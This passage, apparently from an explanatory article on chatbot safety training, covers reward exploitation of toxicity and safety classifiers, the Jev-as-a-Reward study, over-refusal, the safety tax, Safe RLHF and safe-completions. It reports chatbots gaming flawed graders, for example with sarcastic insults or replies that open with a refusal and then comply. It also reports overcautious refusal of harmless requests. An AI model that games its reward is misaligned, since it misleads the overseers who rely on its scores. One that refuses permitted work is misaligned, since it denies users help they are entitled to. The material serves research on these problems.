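Another test casts doubt on whether the features are gone. The researchers estimated the overall shift each method had made to the model's internal state, then cancelled it as the model wrote. In GPT-2, toxicity rose to 0.308 with REPO and 0.315 with DPO, so REPO offered almost no extra protection. In Gemma, toxicity barely rose with either method. Further training can also bring toxic behaviour back after any of these methods, although REPO's models stayed less toxic than DPO's when the researchers tried it. All the models tested were base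 models with no more than about two billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether REPO would work on a large chatbot.

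## When the chatbot exploits the classifier's errors

Training makes high-scoring replies more probable, even when the scores are wrong. If a classifier rates some kind of insult as polite, the chatbot can get as much reward for that insult as for a polite reply. Reward exploitation means gaining reward from the classifier's errors without the improvement the developers wanted. The chatbot can do this without any information about the classifier. If it happens to write an overrated reply, the next update makes similar replies more common.

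### How a small error grows

Suppose a chatbot responds to a provocation politely 90% of the time, with an open insult 9% of the time and with a sarcastic insult 1% of the time. The classifier recognises open insults but mistakes the sarcasm for warmth, so the rewards are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.99. The table applies the exact solution of the penalised objective with a weaker and weaker KL penalty (a smaller β):

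| | Average reward | Replies that are insults |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.87 | 10% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.6% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.97 | 38% |
| β = 0.005 | 0.99 | 97% |

The reward rises at every step. Insults become rarer at first, as the open ones disappear. They then become far more common, because sarcasm scores 0.04 higher than politeness. Before reinforcement learning, the classifier misjudged only one reply in 100, so an ordinary accuracy test would have made it look excellent. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the worst of three responses starts with a probability of 2% but has the highest reward.

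Some classifier errors do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that is wrong by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. Errors matter when they favour some replies over others, and how much the chatbot exploits them also depends on how often it writes the favoured kind of reply.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on mathematics. They used GRPO to train a small model against language models that judged its answers. Some of these judges accepted a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The untrained model almost never produced such answers, so the researchers first taught it to. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the model produced the answer before GRPO training by how often the judge accepted it. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the main runs,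 and in all 12 it first exploited the one with the highest product. Using the judge's acceptance rate alone, the researchers would have predicted the right flaw in only six.

The same reasoning could help with toxicity. Sarcasm that appears in 2% of replies and gets past the classifier half the time would be a more urgent problem than a coded slur that always gets past it but appears once in 10,000 replies. A more accurate classifier should also help. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found less exploitation where the judge was more accurate, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and model.

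### Anthropic's split test and later work

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's assistants exploited errors in their reward models. They split their comparisons, which covered helpfulness and harm in the broad sense, into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained chatbots against one reward model and used the other only to measure the results. The two models gave similar scores until training had used about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, probably because the chatbot was exploiting errors that the other model didn't make. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

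A gap between the scores doesn't prove that the chatbot got worse. Even when the scores agree, the chatbot may not have improved, because both reward models may make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that the split test may understate exploitation because its two reward models came from language models with the same pretraining data. In their experiments, they chose the replies that one reward model scored highest and had other reward models score them. Those built from the same pretrained model as the first overrated the replies more than those built from a different one.

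Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare versions of the chatbot from different stages of training. The reward model overestimated how much people preferred the later versions. The chatbot's exploitation of the reward model's errors explains only part of this overestimate, because the crowdworkers' conversations also differed from the prompts used in training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to follow the effect further but couldn't afford enough human judgments. They used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from most of them. When the researchers trained a language model against a small reward model, the large one's score rose, peaked and fell while the small one's kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the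 large model's score roughly followed

R = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b depend on the small reward model and its data. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak comes at a d of about 4.5, and by 12.2 the whole gain has disappeared. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the peak in this experiment. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

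*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods can have the same problem, even though they don't use a separate reward model. More human data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the amount of drift worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By their formula, ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the KL divergence by only about 2.3.

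The pattern also appears when a language model grades replies against written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same test replies. The scores Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the graders couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always raised the score, increased Claude's average grade late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%.

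### Training against Jev

Unlike these experiments, *Jev-as-a-Reward*, a November 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, used a safety classifier, Jev, as the reward. The study trained two chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO for 300 steps. In the main version, the reward on harmful prompts was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful. On borderline and ordinary prompts, it was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, and some runs added a score for helpfulness.

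The study measures harm broadly, not just toxic language. The researchers asked Jev whether a response helps cause harm to people, property or society, and their question listed hateful or harassing content alongside weapons, crime and self-harm. They give no separate results for toxic language, so a chatbot could do well in this study and still be rude.

A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev rates as safe with at least 93% confidence. A stronger judge that sees only uncertain cases would never catch one. In the tests before training, Jev had 30 confident misses among 267 harmful responses and no confident false alarms. Its confident errors could therefore reward harmful responses but would not punish harmless ones.

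Two other guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made many of the same mistakes as Jev. When the researchers let them set aside the same share of responses as uncertain, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about three of the 30.

#### Share and amount

To see what happened during training, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3Guard judge every response without contributing to the reward. They tracked two measures for harmful prompts. One is the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently missed. The other is the amount of missed harm, which is the number of confident misses relative to all responses. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for Llama, with two runs of each kind:

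| Reward | Harmful responses per 1,000 | Confident misses per 1,000 | Share of harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 103 → 30 | 15 → 5 | 14% → 18% |
| | 139 → 40 | 17 → 13 | 13% → 32% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 77 → 30 | 13 → 5 | 16% → 15% |
| | 132 → 17 | 14 → 5 | 11% → 28% |
| Yes or no | 171 → 165 | 24 → 39 | 14% → 24% |
| | 195 → 124 | 20 → 37 | 10% → 30% |

In the first run, the harm that Jev missed fell by almost two thirds. Its share of the remaining harm still rose, because training reduced the harm Jev could detect at an even faster rate. A developer who looked only at the share would have concluded that the chatbot was exploiting Jev.

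The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, including 4 with Qwen, and the fall was statistically significant in 7. When a second model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the responses instead, the amount fell in 10 of the 11.

With Jev's yes-or-no reward, which the researchers tried only on Llama, missed harm rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. This is probably because 92% of the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts had identical rewards, so the chatbot learned nothing from them. When the reward was the classifier's probability, 70% to 75% of the groups had identical rewards. When GPT-4o-mini gave the yes-or-no verdicts instead, missed harm rose on Llama and fell on Qwen, but none of these changes was significant.

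The study's clearest example of a learned trick comes from two Llama runs that used WildGuard's probability as the reward. In one run, the share of responses that Qwen3Guard rated harmful fell from 8.8% to 0.4%. But the share that gpt-oss-120b rated harmful and WildGuard confidently rated safe rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in the same run. Most of these responses began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard rated only 18 of 310 such responses as unsafe. No person checked them, and the rise was significant in only one of the two runs, so this is only a warning sign.

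#### Safety and over-refusal at the end of training

The researchers also tested the finished chatbots on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. An attack succeeds if the chatbot gives a harmful answer. They measured over-refusal on the safe questions in XSTest and on OR-Bench-Hard, a larger set of questions that look harmful. The last column shows how often a language model preferred the trained chatbot's answer to the original's on ordinary instructions. Each pair of figures comes from two runs:

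| Chatbot and reward | HarmBench attacks that succeed | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | n/a |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 6.8%, 8.0% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Llama, yes or no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 4.8%, 2.8% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
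| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | n/a |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 10.0%, 20.8% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, probability plus helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 24.4%, 10.4% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

With the helpfulness score, Llama became much safer and slightly more helpful than the original. Two Qwen runs with the same settings refused 70.2% and 26.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard questions, so a developer can't predict over-refusal from a single run. The yes-or-no reward also reduced successful attacks, so a developer who tested only on HarmBench would not have noticed the rise in missed harm.

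#### What people thought of the misses

Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had rated unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of the 60, so Qwen3Guard's ratings greatly overstate the number of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed. With so few responses, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 23%.

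The annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.21. In most disagreements, one designated annotator's label was final. Ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed ended up with a "harmful" label. None of these had that label from both annotators, so many of Jev's misses may be cases that people would also dispute. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one.

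The audit covered only runs with a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate than the main runs, so it can't show how many real misses the main runs produced. It also sampled only the end of training, so it can't confirm that missed harm fell. The study used two fairly small chatbots, one training algorithm, two runs per main setting and rewards from only two classifiers. It is good evidence that a probability can work as a reward without the chatbot exploiting it badly, at least with Jev, but the WildGuard results are a reason not to assume the same of every classifier.

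### Checks for a developer

A developer can keep a second toxicity scorer out of training and run it on a sample of replies about every 20 steps. If the rate of toxic replies falls from 5% to 1% according to the training classifier but rises from 5% to 6% according to the second scorer, someone should read the replies on which they disagree. Recording both the share of toxicity that the training classifier misses and the total amount it misses helps, because either figure can mislead on its own.

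The second scorer can't reveal errors that it shares with the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three language models on essays, chatbot replies and other graded texts. On the errors Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were especially likely to make the same mistakes, so a more accurate second scorer isn't necessarily more independent. A toxicity classifier trained on human-labelled comments may therefore be a better check on a guard model than another guard model would be.

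Some developers instead combine several scorers in the reward. Averaging their scores cancels errors that only one scorer makes, but the chatbot can still exploit errors they all share, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against four evaluators found strategies that worked on all of them. A scorer used in the reward also can no longer serve as an independent check.

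People therefore need to read some of the replies that the classifier passed. Flagged replies reveal false alarms, but the abuse that the chatbot has learned to get past the classifier will be among the passed ones. A purely random sample is inefficient. If 0.5% of passed replies are toxic, a random sample of 200 will contain none of them 37% of the time. A developer could take half the sample from replies that the second scorer flags and half at random, which could catch abuse that both scorers miss. Auditors should mark toxic language separately from dangerous help, or the results will have the same ambiguity as Lee and colleagues' study. Even a careful audit can miss rare abuse, and disagreement between auditors can make its results hard to interpret.

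Testing several saved versions of the chatbot, called checkpoints, helps the developer avoid stopping training at a point where the chatbot is less safe. In one of Lee and colleagues' Llama runs with the probability reward, HarmBench attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time at step 100, 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. In a run that used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the figures were 73.0%, 1.7% and 7.7%. The final checkpoint was not the safest in either run. But the checkpoint with the best score may benefit from the test scorer's errors, so the developer should confirm the choice with new prompts and human readers. Testing checkpoints also can't detect abuse that the test prompts don't provoke.

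A change to the classifier can undo all this work. Before using a new version, the developer should run it on the same human-labelled texts and compare its errors with the old version's, as Lee and colleagues did with Jev. Researchers who measure toxicity with Perspective API face the same problem because its scores change over time. For that reason, *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) repeats its toxicity tests with an open classifier, and finds the same relative results.

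However, fixed texts can't show what a chatbot will learn to write when it trains against the new version. Lee and colleagues recommend measuring missed harm again in a new training run after an update, and also repeating the human audit if the developer replaces the classifier. A developer can also train the classifier on the misses that auditors find. This is similar to retraining a reward model on fresh human judgments, which slows exploitation but helps less each time, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

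## Balancing harmlessness and helpfulness

Training a chatbot to be less toxic or dangerous can make it refuse harmless requests. It may also reduce the chatbot's general ability, so that it makes more mistakes in mathematics or programming, for example. Developers need to measure both effects, because a chatbot can solve equations as well as before and still refuse to discuss the history of a slur.

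### Why refusals spread

The reply "I can't help with that" scores well on every harmful prompt, whereas a helpful answer has to be different for every question. Each harmful prompt in training therefore raises the probability of the same refusal. The chatbot also has to learn when to refuse, which is hard because harmful and harmless prompts often look alike.

Suppose refusing earns nothing, answering a harmless prompt earns h, and answering a harmful one costs c. If a fraction p of similar-looking prompts are harmful, refusing all of them earns more on average than answering all of them when

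p > h / (h + c).

If h is 1 and c is 4, the cut-off is 20%, so if a quarter of the training prompts that contain a slur ask for abuse, refusing them all, including the history questions, earns more reward on average than answering them all. This holds until the chatbot learns to tell them apart. If the reward ignores helpfulness, h is zero and refusing earns more whenever there is any risk. This would explain why the chatbot whose only reward was Qwen3Guard's verdict learned to refuse almost everything.

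A developer can raise h, lower c, add harmless prompts to reduce p, or help the chatbot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Rewarding replies that fall between full compliance and refusal also helps.

Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict when a user asks for toxic text, or asks a legitimate question that resembles such a request. Avoiding rudeness towards the user rarely creates this conflict, since a polite answer can be as useful as a rude one. Most of the research below measures harm in the wide sense, where the conflict is more common.

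### Anthropic's over-cautious chatbots

Bai and colleagues ran into over-refusal early in their 2022 work at Anthropic. Many of their chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

The reward model scored the chatbots' replies to red-teaming prompts near the top of the range found in the comparison data, but its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed within the ordinary range, so those replies probably had room to improve. The researchers concluded from this that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

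More harmlessness data of the same kind might not have helped. If refusing is the least harmful reply, a chatbot quickly learns to refuse and can hardly improve on that. The researchers wanted something closer to a "hostage negotiator", a chatbot that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. Their red-teaming data contained few such replies. Because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, the chatbot could learn from the data what to avoid but not what a good reply looks like. In early trials, some workers had tried to provoke the chatbot while choosing its least harmful reply, but they found the task confusing and made mistakes.

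The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Some of their published examples still showed traces of the therapy habit. Even so, the finished chatbots were very helpful and much harder to provoke into harmful replies than chatbots trained only on helpfulness.

### Loss of general ability

Bai and colleagues also checked whether RLHF had made their models worse at other tasks. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Small models lost accuracy. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples, and stayed about the same when it contained some. RLHF also made models that had already been trained on code better at programming.

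The contrast between small and large models may be partly an artefact. The comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so they may have suited models of that size better. The multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The training also rewarded helpfulness, so the results don't show the effect of harmlessness training alone.

Later studies found losses in larger models too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models by combining their weights was the best remedy tested, but a slight loss remained.

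Reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, can lose much more. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it to imitate refusals of 1,000 harmful requests, going through the set five times. One version learned from short refusals with a fixed line of reasoning, and another from refusals with long reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of harmful questions, in the wide sense, that drew a harmful answer:

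| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long, reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals more than erased the model's gains from reasoning training. The reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by seven points and left nearly a third of the answers harmful.

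But the trade-off between safety and ability varied between models. When the researchers trained a DeepSeek model on the reasoned refusals, its accuracy on the science test fell by one point, and harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A related DeepSeek model had written the refusals, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own writing.

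One of their examples shows how the labelling policy affects what counts as a gain in safety. They treat "what is the f word in Spanish?" as a harmful question that the model should refuse. After training on the reasoned refusals, the model still offered vulgar words but no longer gave the right one. A translator might consider the model less capable and no safer.

Huang and colleagues used imitation rather than reinforcement learning and included no mathematics in the safety training. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the loss by mixing mathematics, programming and other tasks into reinforcement learning with GRPO. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o graded the model on identifying the danger, avoiding harmful content, keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering useful advice.

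They also changed the updates. At each step the program calculates one direction that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − min(0, gₛ · gᵣ) / |gᵣ|² × gᵣ,

where gₛ is the safety direction and gᵣ the reasoning direction. Suppose a model had only two weights, with gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−0.5, 1). The safety update would lower the first weight, which reasoning needs to raise. The formula changes gₛ to (0, 1), so the safety update leaves that weight alone.

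Average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge barely moved:

| Size of model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% |

An ordinary GRPO reward for safety alone lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score to 61.8%. Sun and colleagues' method still lowered that model's score on one programming test from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss that isn't visible in the averages. The score fell to 30.1% without the added mathematics and programming tasks, and to 32.5% without the corrected updates. The researchers' proof that their correction prevents conflict holds only to a first approximation, for small updates and for the reasoning tasks in the training mix. Their claim to have effectively eliminated the loss is therefore too strong, but the loss was far smaller than in Huang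 and colleagues' study.

### Safe RLHF and its adjustable penalty

Developers who combine a helpfulness score with a harm score usually have to choose the weights in advance. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) instead sets a limit on harm and adjusts the weight during training. It comes from the Peking University group behind PKU-SafeRLHF.

As in PKU-SafeRLHF, crowdworkers label each reply safe or unsafe and compare replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Here, they judge safety against 14 categories of harm. Workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of harmlessness comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

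The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, R. The other judgments train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful replies. Its loss uses the safe and unsafe labels as well as the comparisons:

L = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂)).

Here y₁ is the more harmful reply, and s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push the scores of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

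Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible reply, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise the average of R, provided that the average of C, plus a margin d, is at most 0.

A larger d makes the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, the training program gives each reply a reward of R − λC, not counting the KL penalty. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

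Suppose a chatbot can give two answers to a prompt. Answer A has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 1.0. Answer B is less helpful but safe, with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of −0.5.

| λ | Answer A: 2.0 − λ | Answer B: 1.2 + 0.5λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.70 |

Answer B scores higher than answer A once λ exceeds 0.53. If the chatbot always gives answer A, its average cost is 1.0, so λ keeps rising until B scores higher. No one has to find the value 0.53 in advance.

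The researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot with little safety training, and added new red-teaming prompts from the second round on. Human raters judged 53.1% of the original chatbot's replies harmful, in the wide sense, compared with 2.5% of the final version's. The final version also gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which converts wins in paired comparisons into ratings. These gains mean raters would prefer it to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

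Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable weight. Using a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less than using their cost model. They ran all these tests on one small chatbot that was unsafe to begin with, which left plenty of room to improve both helpfulness and harmlessness at once.

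### What an average limit allows

In the example above, a chatbot that gives the unsafe answer A a third of the time and B otherwise has an average cost of zero. Its average reward is 1.47, compared with 1.2 if it always gave B. With no margin and no KL penalty, this mixture is the best solution, even though a third of the answers are unsafe. Setting d to 0.5 would rule out A here, but a developer can't calculate the right margin for millions of possible replies.

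Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a reply with a cost of −10 offsets one with a cost of 5, so the average is safe even though the second reply is unsafe. They also started with a model that met the average limit while nearly half its replies were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer.

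They replace each negative cost with zero, so very safe replies no longer offset unsafe ones. Answer B's cost then counts as 0 instead of −0.5, and B wins once λ passes 0.8. λ keeps rising until no reply is unsafe, because only then is the average of these costs zero. In their experiments, the number of unsafe replies fell even when the chatbot already met the limit on average cost. But the stricter rule relies more on the cost model. If the cost model wrongly gives a positive cost to a history lesson that quotes a slur, safe replies elsewhere can't offset it, and training pushes the chatbot away from the lesson.

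*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that this kind of error is common because Safe RLHF's cost model responds more to alarming words than to a reply's meaning. It proposes training the cost model on absolute safety labels instead of comparisons. In its tests, people preferred the resulting chatbot about 60% of the time. Dai and colleagues had found a plain safety classifier less effective as a cost, so the benefit may depend on the labels and classifier used.

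Other researchers strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee any particular probability that the finished model will meet even the limit on average cost, and offers a method that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists that method among several successors to Safe RLHF, including one that limits the whole distribution of costs and another that adapts DPO. Its own method balances reward against cost as the model writes, without changing the model.

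The adjustable multiplier may also fail to settle on a value. Suppose each training step adds a tenth of the average cost to λ, and the chatbot always gives whichever answer scores higher. After six steps of answer A, λ is 0.6 and the chatbot switches to B. B's cost of −0.5 lowers λ by 0.05 per step, so after two more steps λ is 0.5 and the chatbot switches back to A. Real training changes the chatbot gradually, but its behaviour can still oscillate, and the developer might stop training at a bad moment.

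Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that standard methods of this kind guarantee good results only on average over training, but users get the last model. They propose updates that predict the next change in the chatbot and the multiplier, then correct for it, which dampens the oscillation. They prove that the last model reaches the best solution if training can set the probability of every reply directly. For a real neural network, they prove only that it gets close, with a remaining error that depends on the network and the data.

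Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove how fast training converges when it uses human judgments directly, without a reward or cost model. For the faster of their two methods, one part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. Their guarantee again covers the average over training. They tested the methods on an artificial problem with ten states, four actions and simulated human feedback, which is much simpler than training a chatbot. In methods that do use a cost model, proofs about the multiplier cannot correct that model's errors in judging replies.

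### OpenAI's safe-completions

Safe RLHF adjusts how heavily training penalises harm. Safe-completions, an OpenAI training method described by Yuan and colleagues, also rewards replies between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI had previously trained its models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Its o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused when the user worded the same request more suspiciously.

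Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. It has two stages:

1. A reasoning model reads OpenAI's policy and writes a response to each prompt. If the request is harmless, it answers in full. If some details would be dangerous, it gives general guidance without them. If it can't help safely at all, it declines, explains why and offers an alternative. The chatbot learns to imitate the responses that a judge model rates as safe, without seeing the policy in its prompt.
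2. Reinforcement learning then uses the GPT-5 reward described earlier, helpfulness times safety.

Suppose a user wants a letter full of slurs and threats for a neighbour who plays loud music. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Declines the abuse and drafts a firm complaint | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

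The firm complaint is a useful reply whether the user is dangerous or just angry, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, which had ruled out anything that resembled advice for wrongdoing. The new policy is based on whether a reply would make harm materially easier, so the chatbot can describe in general terms how car thieves operate. It should still refuse when the user states a clear intention to do harm.

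Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. More than half concerned illegal activity, and the rest included hate speech, sexual content and private information, so the results mostly concern dangerous help rather than toxic language. One comparison used two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intention was unclear and about equally safe when it was plainly harmless or malicious. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on unclear and harmless prompts, and on malicious prompts they scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Much of this gain on malicious prompts probably reflects better refusals, because the scale gives a bare refusal one point and a refusal with safety advice two.

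The researchers then had people compare the two models' replies to prompts about illegal activity, without showing them OpenAI's policy. They repeated the comparison with o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completions:

| Model | Replies rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
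| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled test is better evidence for the method.

When the new models failed, the harm was usually less severe. On prompts related to biological weapons, a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. However, a chatbot that tries to be partly helpful has more chances to reveal something harmful. The controlled test found a small increase in unsafe replies to malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly mild.

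### Reasoning before refusing

Before safe-completions, OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the written policy before it replies. In principle, this reasoning can keep the model from mistaking a question about killing a Python process for one about violence.

Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that the reasoning a model writes before answering is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision it has already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to each of four open reasoning models and scored the reasoning and the answers with OpenAI's moderation classifier. In most of their reasoning, the models never considered how to carry out the harmful request. When they did, their answers tended to be harmful too.

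One approach trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to explore harmful interpretations in its reasoning and then give a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the reward for the reasoning is its harm score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its harm score. On harmless prompts, the reward is a helpfulness score, which keeps the model from refusing everything.

At first they added the two rewards for harmful prompts and applied the total to the whole output. Suppose the model writes these two responses:

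| Response | Reward for reasoning | Reward for answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores the harmful request, then gives a partly unsafe answer | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Avoids the subject, then gives a safe answer | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The totals are equal, so the pair provides no training signal for GRPO. With separate rewards, GRPO can reinforce the reasoning from one response and the answer from the other.

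In the researchers' experiments, a single total reward for the reasoning and the answer made the reasoning increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. They then skipped training on responses whose answers were already as safe as possible, but the model stopped exploring. Rewarding the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens separately fixed both problems.

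To compare models, Kim and Kumar combined scores for safety on harmful prompts and compliance with harmless prompts that look dangerous. Their model scored 0.930 out of 1, compared with 0.910 when trained on the single total and 0.892 when trained with a safety reward for the answer alone. The combined score is a quadratic mean, so uneven results score higher than even ones with the same average. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance would score 0.906, while one with 90% on both would score 0.900. The differences between the trained models are small, and each model's score is an average of four runs, so the result is promising but needs testing on larger chatbots.

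Sun and colleagues make the opposite choice and reward reasoning that contains no harmful content. The method in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise rewards safe reasoning and safe answers together. Harmful reasoning matters more if users can read it, because it could contain insults or instructions that the answer leaves out. Kim and Kumar report better results than TARS, the model from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, and so do Sun and colleagues, but the two groups used different tests, so it isn't clear which approach reduces over-refusal more.

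### Is the trade-off inherent?

Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability as seemingly unavoidable, and the 2025 survey uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax. Other researchers attribute such trade-offs to how the models are trained. Bai and colleagues attributed part of their chatbots' over-caution to how they had collected their data, and Kim and Kumar blame rewards that treat the reasoning and the answer as a single unit.

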